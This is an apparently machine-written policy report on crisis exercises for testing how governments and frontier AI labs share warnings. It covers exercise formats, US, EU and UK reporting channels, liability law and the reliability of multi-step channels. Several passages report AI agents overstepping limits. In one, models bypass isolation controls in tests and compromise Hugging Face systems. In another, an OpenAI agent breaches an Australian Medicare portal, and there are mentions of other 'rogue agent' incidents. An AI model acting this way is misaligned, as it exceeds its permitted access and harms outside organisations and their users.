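# Tabletop exercises and crisis simulations for testing how governments and frontier AI labs share information

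## What an exercise is and what it can find in an information channel

In a crisis exercise, people respond to an invented emergency as they would in their own jobs, while observers record what they do. Health departments and emergency services have long used exercises to check their plans. Exercises can also test the channels that governments and frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models) use to tell each other about dangerous capabilities, security flaws and incidents. Most of these channels are new, and few have been used in a severe crisis.

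In an invented case, a security engineer at a frontier lab discovers at 11:40 on a Thursday night that someone with a stolen account has used the lab's model to find a flaw in the control software of water plants. A government agency needs the details by six in the morning, when the plants change shift and can most easily switch to manual control. The lab's playbook, its written procedure for such incidents, requires staff to notify the appropriate government partner without undue delay, but it includes no name or telephone number for that partner. The engineer phones the duty lawyer, who wants an hour to check whether notifying the agency would count as a formal report under the law. A colleague has the mobile number of one official, who is asleep. At 2:30 the engineer emails the agency's general address, and a clerk opens the message at 9:15.

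A careful reader of the playbook might have caught the missing number, but the lawyer's hour is harder to catch because it comes from a question nobody had put to the lawyer before. Suppose also that the lab's staff believe the agency watches its mailbox at night, while the agency's staff believe that a lab with urgent news would telephone. Each organisation's procedure makes sense by itself, but each relies on a wrong assumption about the other. If the engineer, the lawyer and the agency's duty officer sit in one room and someone asks the engineer whom to ring, the mismatch will probably come out within minutes. The UK Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) says that nobody should consider a plan reliable until an exercise has shown that it works.

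Such surprises are well documented in public health. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) reports on 31 exercises with health departments in 13 US states, most of them about outbreaks such as smallpox, botulism or pandemic influenza. In a few places, police officers learned during the exercise that transporting laboratory samples was their job. State departments were often surprised by how much help local ones asked for. Health officials usually told police and ambulance crews quickly that something serious was happening, but many crews then had to wait to learn what the disease could do to them and how to protect themselves. The paper is good evidence of the kinds of fault that exercises find, but weak evidence of how common those faults are, because the departments were not a random sample and the paper gives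 no count of how many had each problem.

Channels have two kinds of fault, which need different repairs. A seam is a point where information must pass between two organisations, teams or legal regimes. The engineer's email crossed a seam between the lab and the agency, and the warning was held up there for almost seven hours. A named night officer and a telephone number would fix that. A gap is information that someone needs but that nobody has the task, the right or the means to send. In the invented case, the water plants need to know which version of the software has the flaw. The lab knows the version but not which plants run it, and the agency has a list of the plants but is not allowed to forward the lab's confidential email. Somebody must first get permission to tell the plants, so faster staff would not help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and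 Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI companies, attributes some failures of this sort to the receiving end, where no one is clearly responsible for taking in a given kind of information or acting on it.

### The standard kinds of exercise

The usual vocabulary for exercises comes from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), in its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). FEMA still runs the programme and invited public comment on its documentation in June 2026, in the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). FEMA distinguishes seven kinds of exercise. Participants talk in seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games, and they act in drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises.

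| Kind | What people do | What it could show in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to presentations on plans, powers or procedures | Whether staff know that the playbook exists |
| Workshop | Write something together, such as a procedure or an agreement | What the missing contact entry should contain |
| Tabletop exercise | Say what they would do as an invented crisis unfolds, without using real systems | That lab and agency expect different things of each other |
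| Game | Make moves under set rules, often in two or more teams, and face the consequences | What the lab does if the intruder notices and changes tactics |
| Drill | Carry out one function inside a single organisation, against a known standard | Whether the night shift can find the right number and ring it in ten minutes |
| Functional exercise | Send real messages and take real decisions from their usual posts, while organisers simulate events in the field | Where the warning has got to at one, two and three in the morning |
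| Full-scale exercise | Do the same with people and equipment actually moving, often across several agencies | Whether the plants can go over to manual control by six |

FEMA recommends a discussion when people need to review a new plan, and an operations-based exercise when the question is whether they can carry it out. If an engineer in a tabletop exercise says a call would take five minutes, that is a forecast, and only a functional exercise tests it. But a functional exercise takes far more staff time, so it makes little sense to keep a night shift up for one to find problems a discussion would reveal, such as a missing telephone number in the playbook. FEMA recommends a series of exercises that grow more complex over the years, though not necessarily in the order of the table.

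FEMA defines a drill as an activity within one organisation, which is a greater limit when testing an information channel than when testing a fire brigade. A drill at the lab can show that a warning goes out in time, and a drill at the agency can show that the duty officer knows what to do with one. Both can go well even if the lab is calling a number the agency stopped using last year. To test the connection between them, planners need both organisations in the same exercise.

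The names also vary between countries. The Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice* annexes list a "stress test", a discussion that challenges the players' planning assumptions and operating procedures. FEMA's list of seven types has no separate entry for it. Anyone who commissions an exercise, or reads a claim that a channel has passed one, should therefore ask what the players did.

### From objective to retest

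FEMA's cycle sets the objective before the scenario. In its model objective, staff of the fictional Central City must receive, write and send a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of the first notification, following a named annex of the city's emergency plan. An evaluator can judge whether they met this objective because it specifies who acts, what they do, how fast and under which document. An equivalent for the invented case would be that the lab's night security lead reaches the agency's duty officer by telephone within 30 minutes of judging a finding serious, using only the playbook. The playbook restriction prevents a colleague's private contacts from making up for gaps in the procedure.

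In the design stage, the planners choose the kind of exercise and the participants, then write the scenario and a timed list of injects. An inject is a piece of scenario information given to a chosen player at a chosen time. FEMA wants the list to include each inject's sender, recipient, message and expected response, and the objective it serves. The players then carry out the exercise, which ends with a "hotwash", a discussion of their strengths and mistakes while they still remember them.

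FEMA separates evaluation into two steps. Evaluators first reconstruct who told whom, when and how, and only then look for causes. This order is sensible because the same events can have several explanations. In the invented case, the reconstruction shows that an email was sent at 2:30 and that nobody opened it until 9:15. Perhaps nobody staffs the mailbox at night, or the night staff saw the message but did not recognise the sender. New staffing would fix only the first problem.

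The findings and their evidence go into an after-action report. The participating organisations meet to agree on the report and draw up an improvement plan, which lists corrective actions, each with an owner and a deadline. They should also decide which actions need another exercise to test whether the repair works. This follow-up often fails. Dausey and colleagues found fairly consistently that health departments were rediscovering gaps that earlier exercises or real emergencies had exposed. Legis1 reported in 2026, based on a Congressional Research Service analysis, that the US federal government has no formal system for tracking lessons across its national exercises.

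### Who does what

The players are the people being tested, and they should be those who would do the work in a real emergency. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents the scenario, asks the players questions and keeps the discussion on the objectives. A functional exercise is mostly steered by a control group, whose staff run the scenario, release the injects and play every absent organization. The Cabinet Office advises seating the control group away from the players. Evaluators observe and record performance against criteria the planners set beforehand. An exercise director approves the objectives at the start and signs off the report at the end.

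The control group needs particular care when an exercise tests an information channel. If the agency declines to take part, a member of the control group has to play its duty officer, and that person is awake, expects the call and knows the scenario. The exercise can then test the lab's side of the channel but very little of the agency's. Controllers may also have to step in when players have not done what the scenario needs, using what FEMA calls a contingency inject. For example, if the lab's warning never reaches the agency, the control group might supply it so that the exercise can continue. That may be a good decision, but the evaluators must record that the channel failed and that the control group delivered the warning. Otherwise the after-action report will wrongly show that the agency received it from the lab. FEMA accepts that one person may serve as both controller and evaluator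 where staff are short. This is a poor way to save staff in a channel exercise, because the person who plays the agency on the telephone would also be judging whether the lab's message was clear.

### Training people, testing a plan, exploring a problem

An exercise can train people, test a procedure or explore an open question, and the organisers should behave differently in each case. Suppose the engineer in a tabletop exercise cannot find the agency's number. A facilitator who is training the engineer should stop and explain where to look, but one who is testing the playbook should keep quiet and let the time pass, since any hint would spoil the result. In an exploratory exercise, the agency might ask the lab to leave the stolen account open so that investigators can watch the intruder. No rule covers the request and nobody can mark an answer right or wrong, so a good result would be a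 list of questions for lawyers and senior managers. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports scenarios for a revolt against AI companies that seem closer to exploration than to a test of any channel.

Dausey and colleagues came to think that planners must decide whether an exercise's priority is to train staff, build relationships or evaluate performance. They had initially assumed that a single exercise could do all three. Help from the facilitator suits training but biases an evaluation, and correcting someone in front of other agencies can damage the relationships the exercise was meant to build.

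Official practice is less strict about choosing between testing and teaching. In the Cabinet Office's specimen objectives, one exercise tests whether a national crisis cell can run at full capacity for 48 hours, rehearses staff and improves their understanding of a catastrophic environmental accident. The research is also too thin to settle the matter. A rapid review, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (2025), found only 15 studies that met its criteria, including the 2007 paper, which did not compare designs under controlled conditions. Still, the reason for choosing applies directly to an information channel, because an evaluator cannot measure how long a warning takes if a facilitator keeps helping it along. Organisers who want some of both can stay silent during play and teach in the hotwash afterwards.

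### Sharing, reporting and response

The information channel between a lab and a government usually consists of more than one arrangement. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that people often treat as one.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety and security knowledge | Formal notice to an authority that an event meeting set criteria has happened | Work to contain an incident and recover from it while it is under way |
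| Timing | Ongoing | After the incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Several directions | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Shared learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

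The Forum's members are large AI companies that may have to file such reports, so its warnings against broad reporting duties and hasty deadlines also suit their interests. The distinction between the three activities is still useful. They fail in different ways, so an organiser who tests one learns little about the others, though the brief does not draw this conclusion.

Sharing depends on trust, and it typically fails because companies say nothing. The Forum warns that companies will hold back if taking part in a sharing scheme might expose them to a reporting duty. A crisis scenario is a bad way to test for this, because in a crisis almost everyone agrees that somebody must be told. A better test gives the lab a worrying but minor finding that it has no obligation to share, involves the lab's real lawyers, and tracks what happens over days or weeks.

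Reporting depends on whether an event meets a threshold, when the report is due and who should receive it. A test should therefore use an event close to the threshold and check whether staff recognise it, when they think the reporting period began and whether they send the notice to the right office. It should also show how much they can truthfully report by the deadline. The Forum cautions that a deadline that assumes the causes have already been fully analysed will produce unreliable reports.

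A response needs people who can act and information that moves back and forth while they do. The brief distinguishes a mechanism for receiving reports from a capacity to act on them. In the invented case, the lab could file a complete and punctual report before dawn and pass any test of reporting, while the water plants remained as exposed as they were at midnight. Only an exercise that continues past notification, with the agency's own staff at their posts, would reveal that failure to act.

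Testing sharing, reporting and response separately leaves out the problem of deciding which of them a call belongs to. At 11:40 at night the engineer does not know, and the lawyer spends the hour deciding. Once each activity works by itself, it is worth running a scenario in which the players have to make that decision under time pressure, with evaluators who judge each activity separately.

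## The channels to be tested and the points where each can break

In December 2026, a US lab with urgent information can choose among several official recipients, and most of these arrangements are less than two years old. Exercise planners need to know who sends what to whom on each channel, whether reporting is voluntary, and how the law protects those who report.

| Channel | Who sends what to whom | Voluntary? | Protection for the sender, or penalty for silence |
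|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Five labs give a US government testing centre access to models, and the centre returns its findings | Yes | The terms of each agreement |
| Early-access framework, June 2026 | Developers give federal agencies early access to new models | Yes | Whatever terms agencies and developers settle |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Member companies tell one another about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Yes | The agreement, plus the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for cyber threat data |
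| Gold Eagle, July 2026 | Companies send software flaws to a federal clearinghouse, which sends out priorities and fixes | Yes | Unclear at launch |
| AI information sharing and analysis centre | A planned body would pass AI security threats between infrastructure sectors | Presumably | Undecided |
| White House accord and AI task force, September 2026 | Six developers have made commitments, and the task force is discussing incident reports | Yes | No new legal protection so far |
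| ANCHOR-CI, July 2026 | Infrastructure operators and agencies discuss threats in councils | Yes | Exemption from open-meeting rules, but no liability shield |
| California's SB 53 | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | No | Reports are exempt from public-records requests; civil penalties for silence |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers report critical safety incidents to the state | No | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
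| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office | No | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| UK AI Security Institute | Labs give the institute access to models, and it returns its findings | Yes | The terms of each agreement |

### Voluntary channels in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has testing agreements with five labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Under these agreements, a lab lets CAISI's staff examine a model, and the staff tell the lab what they find. The president's AI Action Plan assigned CAISI to work with leading developers to protect companies from AI security risks, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic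 to Promote Secure AI Innovation*.

CAISI also chairs TRAINS, a task force in which agencies test models together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health among the first members, and reports that more than ten agencies took part by May 2026. A worrying biology result can therefore reach officials who understand it. But joint testing is planned in advance, and NIST's description of the task force doesn't mention a desk for emergencies.

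President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 added another channel between labs and the government. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their newest models, with the National Security Agency (NSA) in a central role. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, assigns its section on frontier models to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CAISI and the NSA may therefore both examine the same model, and the lab's staff could easily assume that anything they tell one agency will reach the other. A simple test is for organisers to give CAISI's player a finding and see whether the NSA's player learns of it.

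The main arrangement among the companies is the Frontier Model Forum's. *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information that member firms agreed in March 2025 to exchange: flaws in models, such as ways to get around safeguards; threats, such as groups trying to steal or tamper with a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or hacking. The Forum's mandate extends to sharing with government and civil society, but the agreement is between the firms. Every member could know about a dangerous flaw while no official did, so an exercise that ends when the other labs have been told does not test any link to government.

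The June order also created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. White House (2026) announced its launch in July, backed by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department), and said the clearinghouse was already receiving and ranking flaws. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), reads the order as meant to connect companies that look for flaws with AI models, software makers that write the patches, and infrastructure operators that install them. Industry takes part voluntarily, as K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes. In August, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), CISA and the Treasury launched a reporting tool that helps staff spot duplicate reports and check whether a flaw is real.

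Critics mostly doubt what will happen after a flaw is reported. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out that at launch the administration had not specified which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order anyone to make them. Mayer Brown adds that the announcement left open who may take part, how long findings stay among participants, and whether a software maker may warn customers outside the programme. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

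The question about customers is probably the most useful of these for an exercise. In the invented case of the water plants, suppose the company that makes the control software learns of the flaw through Gold Eagle, and the plants are not participants. If the company's staff do not know whether they may pass the warning on, it will not reach the plants.

The planned AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) is further from operation. An ISAC is a membership body through which companies, usually in one industry, pool warnings about threats. Trump's AI Action Plan called on the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to set one up for AI, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC built around a technology. In February 2026 a senior CISA official, Nick Andersen, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew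 of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Organisers can include an AI-ISAC in a scenario, but they would be exploring a design and could not claim to have tested a channel.

The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), which six developers signed in September. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that a task force will implement it and that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let industry set up its own standards body. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that by early December the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January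 2027.

The task force has a subcommittee on incident reporting and response. On 12 November its members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, as well as standards for developers' reports of safety incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters account of the meeting, describes possible approaches but no adopted rule.

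CISA's role is uncertain. The agency has long experience with infrastructure operators and has issued a voluntary playbook for sharing AI security information (CISA, 2025). Yet Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA has been absent from public discussions of the task force, and experts told him that the group could have trouble working with operators as a result. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that CISA lacked "the bench strength" to contribute to AI policy as it normally would. CISA may still be involved in private discussions. An exercise could test the connection by asking the task force's staff whom they would call at CISA, and then calling that person.

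There are many channels and each carries only part of the information, so some people want a single place to combine it. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre, an office where several agencies combine what they know.

### Duties to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency. The statute leaves the choice of authority to the developer, so staff must work out for themselves who should receive the most urgent reports.

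New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A lab could have to report the same incident to both states at different times, perhaps with different facts available.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. The Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The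 EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Act's reach is already disputed. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers agents that escape from a lab's own tests, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

All these duties apply only above a threshold, which excludes much of what a government would want to know. SB 53 mainly covers events that have already hurt people, such as a loss of control that causes injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. In the invented case, nobody is hurt and the model does what the intruder asks, so the engineer's finding would probably not qualify. The warning that the water plants need would then go through a voluntary channel or not be sent at all.

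The UK's AI Security Institute examines models that labs voluntarily give it, while the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, handles cyber emergencies. Information about an AI-related cyber threat may therefore have to pass between the two bodies. A British exercise could start with a finding at the institute at six on a Friday evening and record when the centre's incident staff first hear of it.

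### What protects a lab that speaks up

When a lab's lawyer asks for an hour before the lab shares information, the concern is often what the company could lose by sharing. The main US law that addresses this is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. "The 2015 Act" is a safer name in a playbook than the common "CISA 2015", which can be confused with the agency CISA. The Act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share cyber threat indicators with the government or each other, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that the public cannot obtain the shared material through freedom of information requests, and that sharing it does not waive legal privilege.

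As of early December 2026, the Act is in force but due to expire on the 11th. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and since then Congress has let it lapse at times and extended it only for short periods. According to the Congressional Research Service, one extension ran to 30 January 2026 and the next to 30 September, and a law of 2 September moved the date to 11 December. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that 35 business groups have asked for ten more years. The House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants limits on government pressure over online speech in exchange for his support.

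The uncertainty may do less harm than the business groups suggest, at least among established participants. Daniel, who now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but he thought the Act's status had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share. This is one person's impression, but such an effect would matter for frontier labs because most of them are new to this kind of exchange.

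Even when it is in force, the Act has gaps. It covers only cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, so it probably would not cover a lab's warning that its model can help design a pathogen. Daniel believes the present definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would add terms for things like distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

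For data sent to the federal government, the liability shield applies, with limited exceptions, only if the company uses the process that DHS runs. An engineer who calls a contact at the NSA or the Treasury instead may reach someone more useful but lose the protection. A good question for the lab's real lawyers during play is whether a report to Gold Eagle counts. The scenario should also state whether the Act is in force, since the right answer could change between 10 and 12 December.

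Conversations are harder to protect than data. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) let officials and infrastructure companies discuss security problems in private. DHS closed it in March 2025, and Smart Cities Dive reports that some sectors then stopped raising certain sensitive issues with the government. A former DHS official said in CyberScoop's *Sources* that the 2015 Act covers a company's "one to one" conversation with the government, while CIPAC also covered "one-to-many" meetings with several agencies and other companies. The Act also protects sharing between companies, so this contrast overstates the legal difference. The official still identifies a practical problem, because a crisis call with four agencies and two rival labs is a one-to-many conversation.

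CIPAC's successor is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reported that DHS set it up through a notice of 1 July 2026, which puts CISA in charge and exempts the councils from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law on open advisory meetings. ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protections. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC, told Smart Cities Dive that industry leaders had counted on those protections to speak candidly.

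CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, an opinion piece by a former CISA employee, points out that the exemption for private meetings does not protect records from freedom of information requests, although many people believe it does. The piece is hopeful about the councils because they can cross sector boundaries and one of them could deal with AI threats.

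Labs have no obvious seat on those councils. The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of them. A sector normally has a lead agency, which gives a power company a default contact in a crisis that a lab lacks. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* describes a proposal from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation to make AI a sector led by CISA. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, predicts a turf war over that role because Commerce and the Treasury have been more prominent in AI policy. He adds that under ANCHOR-CI the head of CISA can place individual companies in an existing sector, which would be quicker.

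### Eight steps from discovery to action

On any of these channels, a warning has to get through eight steps before it does any good.

| Step | What has to happen | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone notices the event | The evidence sits in a log that nobody reads for weeks |
| Recognise as reportable | Staff see that someone outside needs to know | They file it as an ordinary bug |
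| Authorise | A person with the power to release the information agrees | The only such person is asleep, or wants more facts first |
| Choose the recipient | The sender picks an office that can use the news | The sender picks the office it knows best |
| Send | The message leaves with enough detail to be useful | For want of a secure link, the sender cuts the detail |
| Receive | A person at the other end opens it | The mailbox has no night staff |
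| Interpret | The recipient understands what it means and how urgent it is | An official takes a serious finding for a routine one |
| Act | Someone reduces the danger | The recipient may not forward it to those who could |

The hardest step depends on the channel. When a law specifies which events must be reported, by when and to which office, authorising a report and choosing its recipient should be fairly easy, and the harder step is recognising that an event qualifies. Voluntary channels have few thresholds, but someone has to approve each message, and choosing among many possible recipients is slow.

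Detection can also depend on two organisations. EconoTimes reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls during internal tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face separately described an intrusion by an autonomous agent. In such a case, neither the lab that sees a failed test nor the victim that sees an attack can understand the whole incident until they share information.

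Whether a message is understood depends on who is on duty. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, finds that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government is trying to catch up (CNAS, 2025). A message that alarms the lab's staff may therefore look like jargon to the official who opens it. Organisers can test for this by giving an unbriefed official the lab's actual message and asking what it means and how soon someone must act.

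### The arithmetic of a chain

The chance that a warning gets all the way through is the product of the chances that each of the eight steps succeeds, P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈. With an invented success rate of 95% for every step, P is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. A channel can thus fail about one time in three even when each person in it does the job 95% of the time.

If one step, say authorisation, works only 60% of the time while the other seven stay at 95%, the whole chain works 42% of the time. Raising the weak step to 90% brings the chain to 63%. Raising the other seven to 99% instead brings it to only 56%, probably for much more effort, and even if those seven never failed, the chain would work only 60% of the time. This is a strong argument for finding the weakest step before spending money on training everyone.

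Relaying a warning adds steps, which further lowers the chance that it succeeds. If the agency has to pass the warning to the water plants, its staff must also authorise the message, choose recipients and send it, and the plants must receive it, interpret it and act. That makes 13 steps, and if each succeeds 95% of the time, all 13 succeed 51% of the time.

A second route helps most when it shares no steps with the first. If two routes each work 42% of the time and are fully independent, at least one succeeds 66% of the time. If both need approval from the same hard-to-reach lawyer, and that approval comes through 60% of the time, the figure drops to about 55%. Planners with a backup channel should check whether the same person has to approve both routes.

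These calculations assume that the steps are independent, which means that success at one does not change the odds of success at another. The product is exact without this assumption if p₂ is the rate of recognition among detected events, p₃ is the rate of authorisation among recognised events, and so on. The assumption matters most when the rates come from separate drills, which do not supply those figures because each drill begins with the earlier steps already done, usually on an easy case.

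Real incidents vary in difficulty, and a hard incident is hard at several steps. Suppose half of all incidents are clear, with every step certain to succeed, and half are ambiguous, with every step 90% likely to succeed. Each step still succeeds 95% of the time on average, but the whole chain now works 72% of the time, compared with 66% if the steps were independent. For the ambiguous incidents alone, it works 43% of the time. If those are also the dangerous incidents, as they may well be with a new technology, the 72% average overstates how reliable the chain is in a dangerous incident.

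Improving one step can also make another worse. A lab that lowers its threshold will miss fewer serious events but send more trivial ones, and the officials who read them may start to skim. The formula also ignores time unless the planners count a step as a success only when it leaves enough time for the rest. In the invented case, the lawyer's hour might not matter at midnight but could make the warning too late at half past five.

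### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

Few facts about this case are public, but they include when the breach happened and when the government learned of it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

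The delay may have begun at detection. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. OpenAI may have found these cases late, while searching old records, and staff may have reported them promptly once they knew. Or the company may have known in June and taken the summer to decide. The dates fit both explanations equally well, but the first would call for better monitoring and the second for faster approval.

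The next possible point of failure is recognizing that an incident is serious. Someone who judges incidents by the damage they cause might reasonably have given this one low priority. The prime minister applied a different standard, under which an intrusion into a government health system is serious whatever it damages. A lab whose playbook ranks incidents only by harm would miss that, and a tabletop exercise that included a foreign official would probably expose the gap in a few minutes.

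The channel can also break when a lab has to choose whom to notify. None of the reporting laws described above would have required OpenAI to notify the Australian government. SB 53 requires reports to a Californian office and probably would not have covered the event, the EU's law requires reports to Brussels, and New York's law was not yet in effect. OpenAI's staff would have had to choose between, for example, Services Australia, which runs Medicare, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber incidents.

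An exercise based on this case should therefore start before the lab makes a telephone call, because the steps most likely to fail come before that call. It could open with an ambiguous line in an agent's activity log and a victim in a country where the lab has no usual contact. The evaluators would record separately when the lab could first have known, when someone did know, when someone decided to report it, and when an official who could act on the message understood it.

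### The bank chiefs, 7 April 2026

In April, a warning about a new AI model reached large US banks quickly, but through an improvised channel. Anthropic had restricted the model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models, and was giving it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of the banks at short notice to warn them.

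The early steps were unusually easy. Anthropic had found the capability in its own model and already judged it too dangerous for general release, so nobody had to argue about whether it was worth reporting. The recipients were easy to choose because there are few large banks and the two officials had the standing to summon the banks' heads. No reporting law required the warning, because it concerned a model's capability and no incident had occurred.

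Almost no standing channel could have carried the warning. CIPAC had been gone for a year, the AI-ISAC had still been under discussion in February, and Gold Eagle and ANCHOR-CI did not yet exist. The warning depended on two people who happened to be available and to agree that it was urgent.

It is less clear what the bankers could do with the news. Chief executives do not patch software, so each had to relay the warning to a security team, and secondhand accounts of technical dangers lose detail. The danger was also hard to interpret. Two months later, an outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A bank that heard only that the model could hack could not have known whether to search for unknown flaws or patch known ones faster.

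The same method would not work in every sector. Officials can gather a few bank chiefs in a room, but the United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, many with no full-time security staff. An organiser could replay the April warning with water in place of banking, or with the Treasury secretary unreachable on a long flight. The players could now send the warning to Gold Eagle, but it handles particular flaws, while the April warning was about a general ability to exploit them. The players would have to decide whether to send it there anyway, and someone at the clearinghouse would have to decide what to do with a report that names no product and has no patch.

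## Choosing a format: what different exercises exposed in other security fields

An organiser who has mapped a channel and suspects where it is weakest still has to decide how to test it. Governments have run crisis exercises in cyber defence, electricity, finance and counter-terrorism since the 1990s, often with private companies, and the official reports are fairly frank about what went wrong. The reports also suggest that the format largely determines which faults an exercise reveals. A tabletop exercise can show that two agencies both think they are in charge, but probably not that the night staff ignore an alarm.

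### Eligible Receiver 97, an unannounced attack

In June 1997, an NSA team broke into US military computers to see how the Defense Department would respond. The exercise, Eligible Receiver 97, ran from 9 to 13 June, and most participants had no advance notice, according to E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years*. A declassified briefing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, lists participants from the Joint Staff, five military commands, the CIA, the FBI and the State, Justice and Transportation departments, among others.

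The planners combined several formats. In the scenario, hackers working for North Korea and Iran attacked power grids and emergency telephone lines in eight cities. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* explains that this part was a tabletop game that supplied events for the rest of the exercise. The attack on military networks was real. The NSA team got into many systems with commonly available tools, changed and removed data, and interrupted email and telephone service. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018), which draws on newly released documents, adds that role players hijacked a ship at sea.

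A test attack on one's own government needs legal authorisation. According to Slate's *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (2016), the NSA's lawyers relied on a 1990 directive that allowed such tests with the defence secretary's written consent. They also limited the attackers to commercially available equipment and software. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs authorised the scenario in February, so preparation took at least four months.

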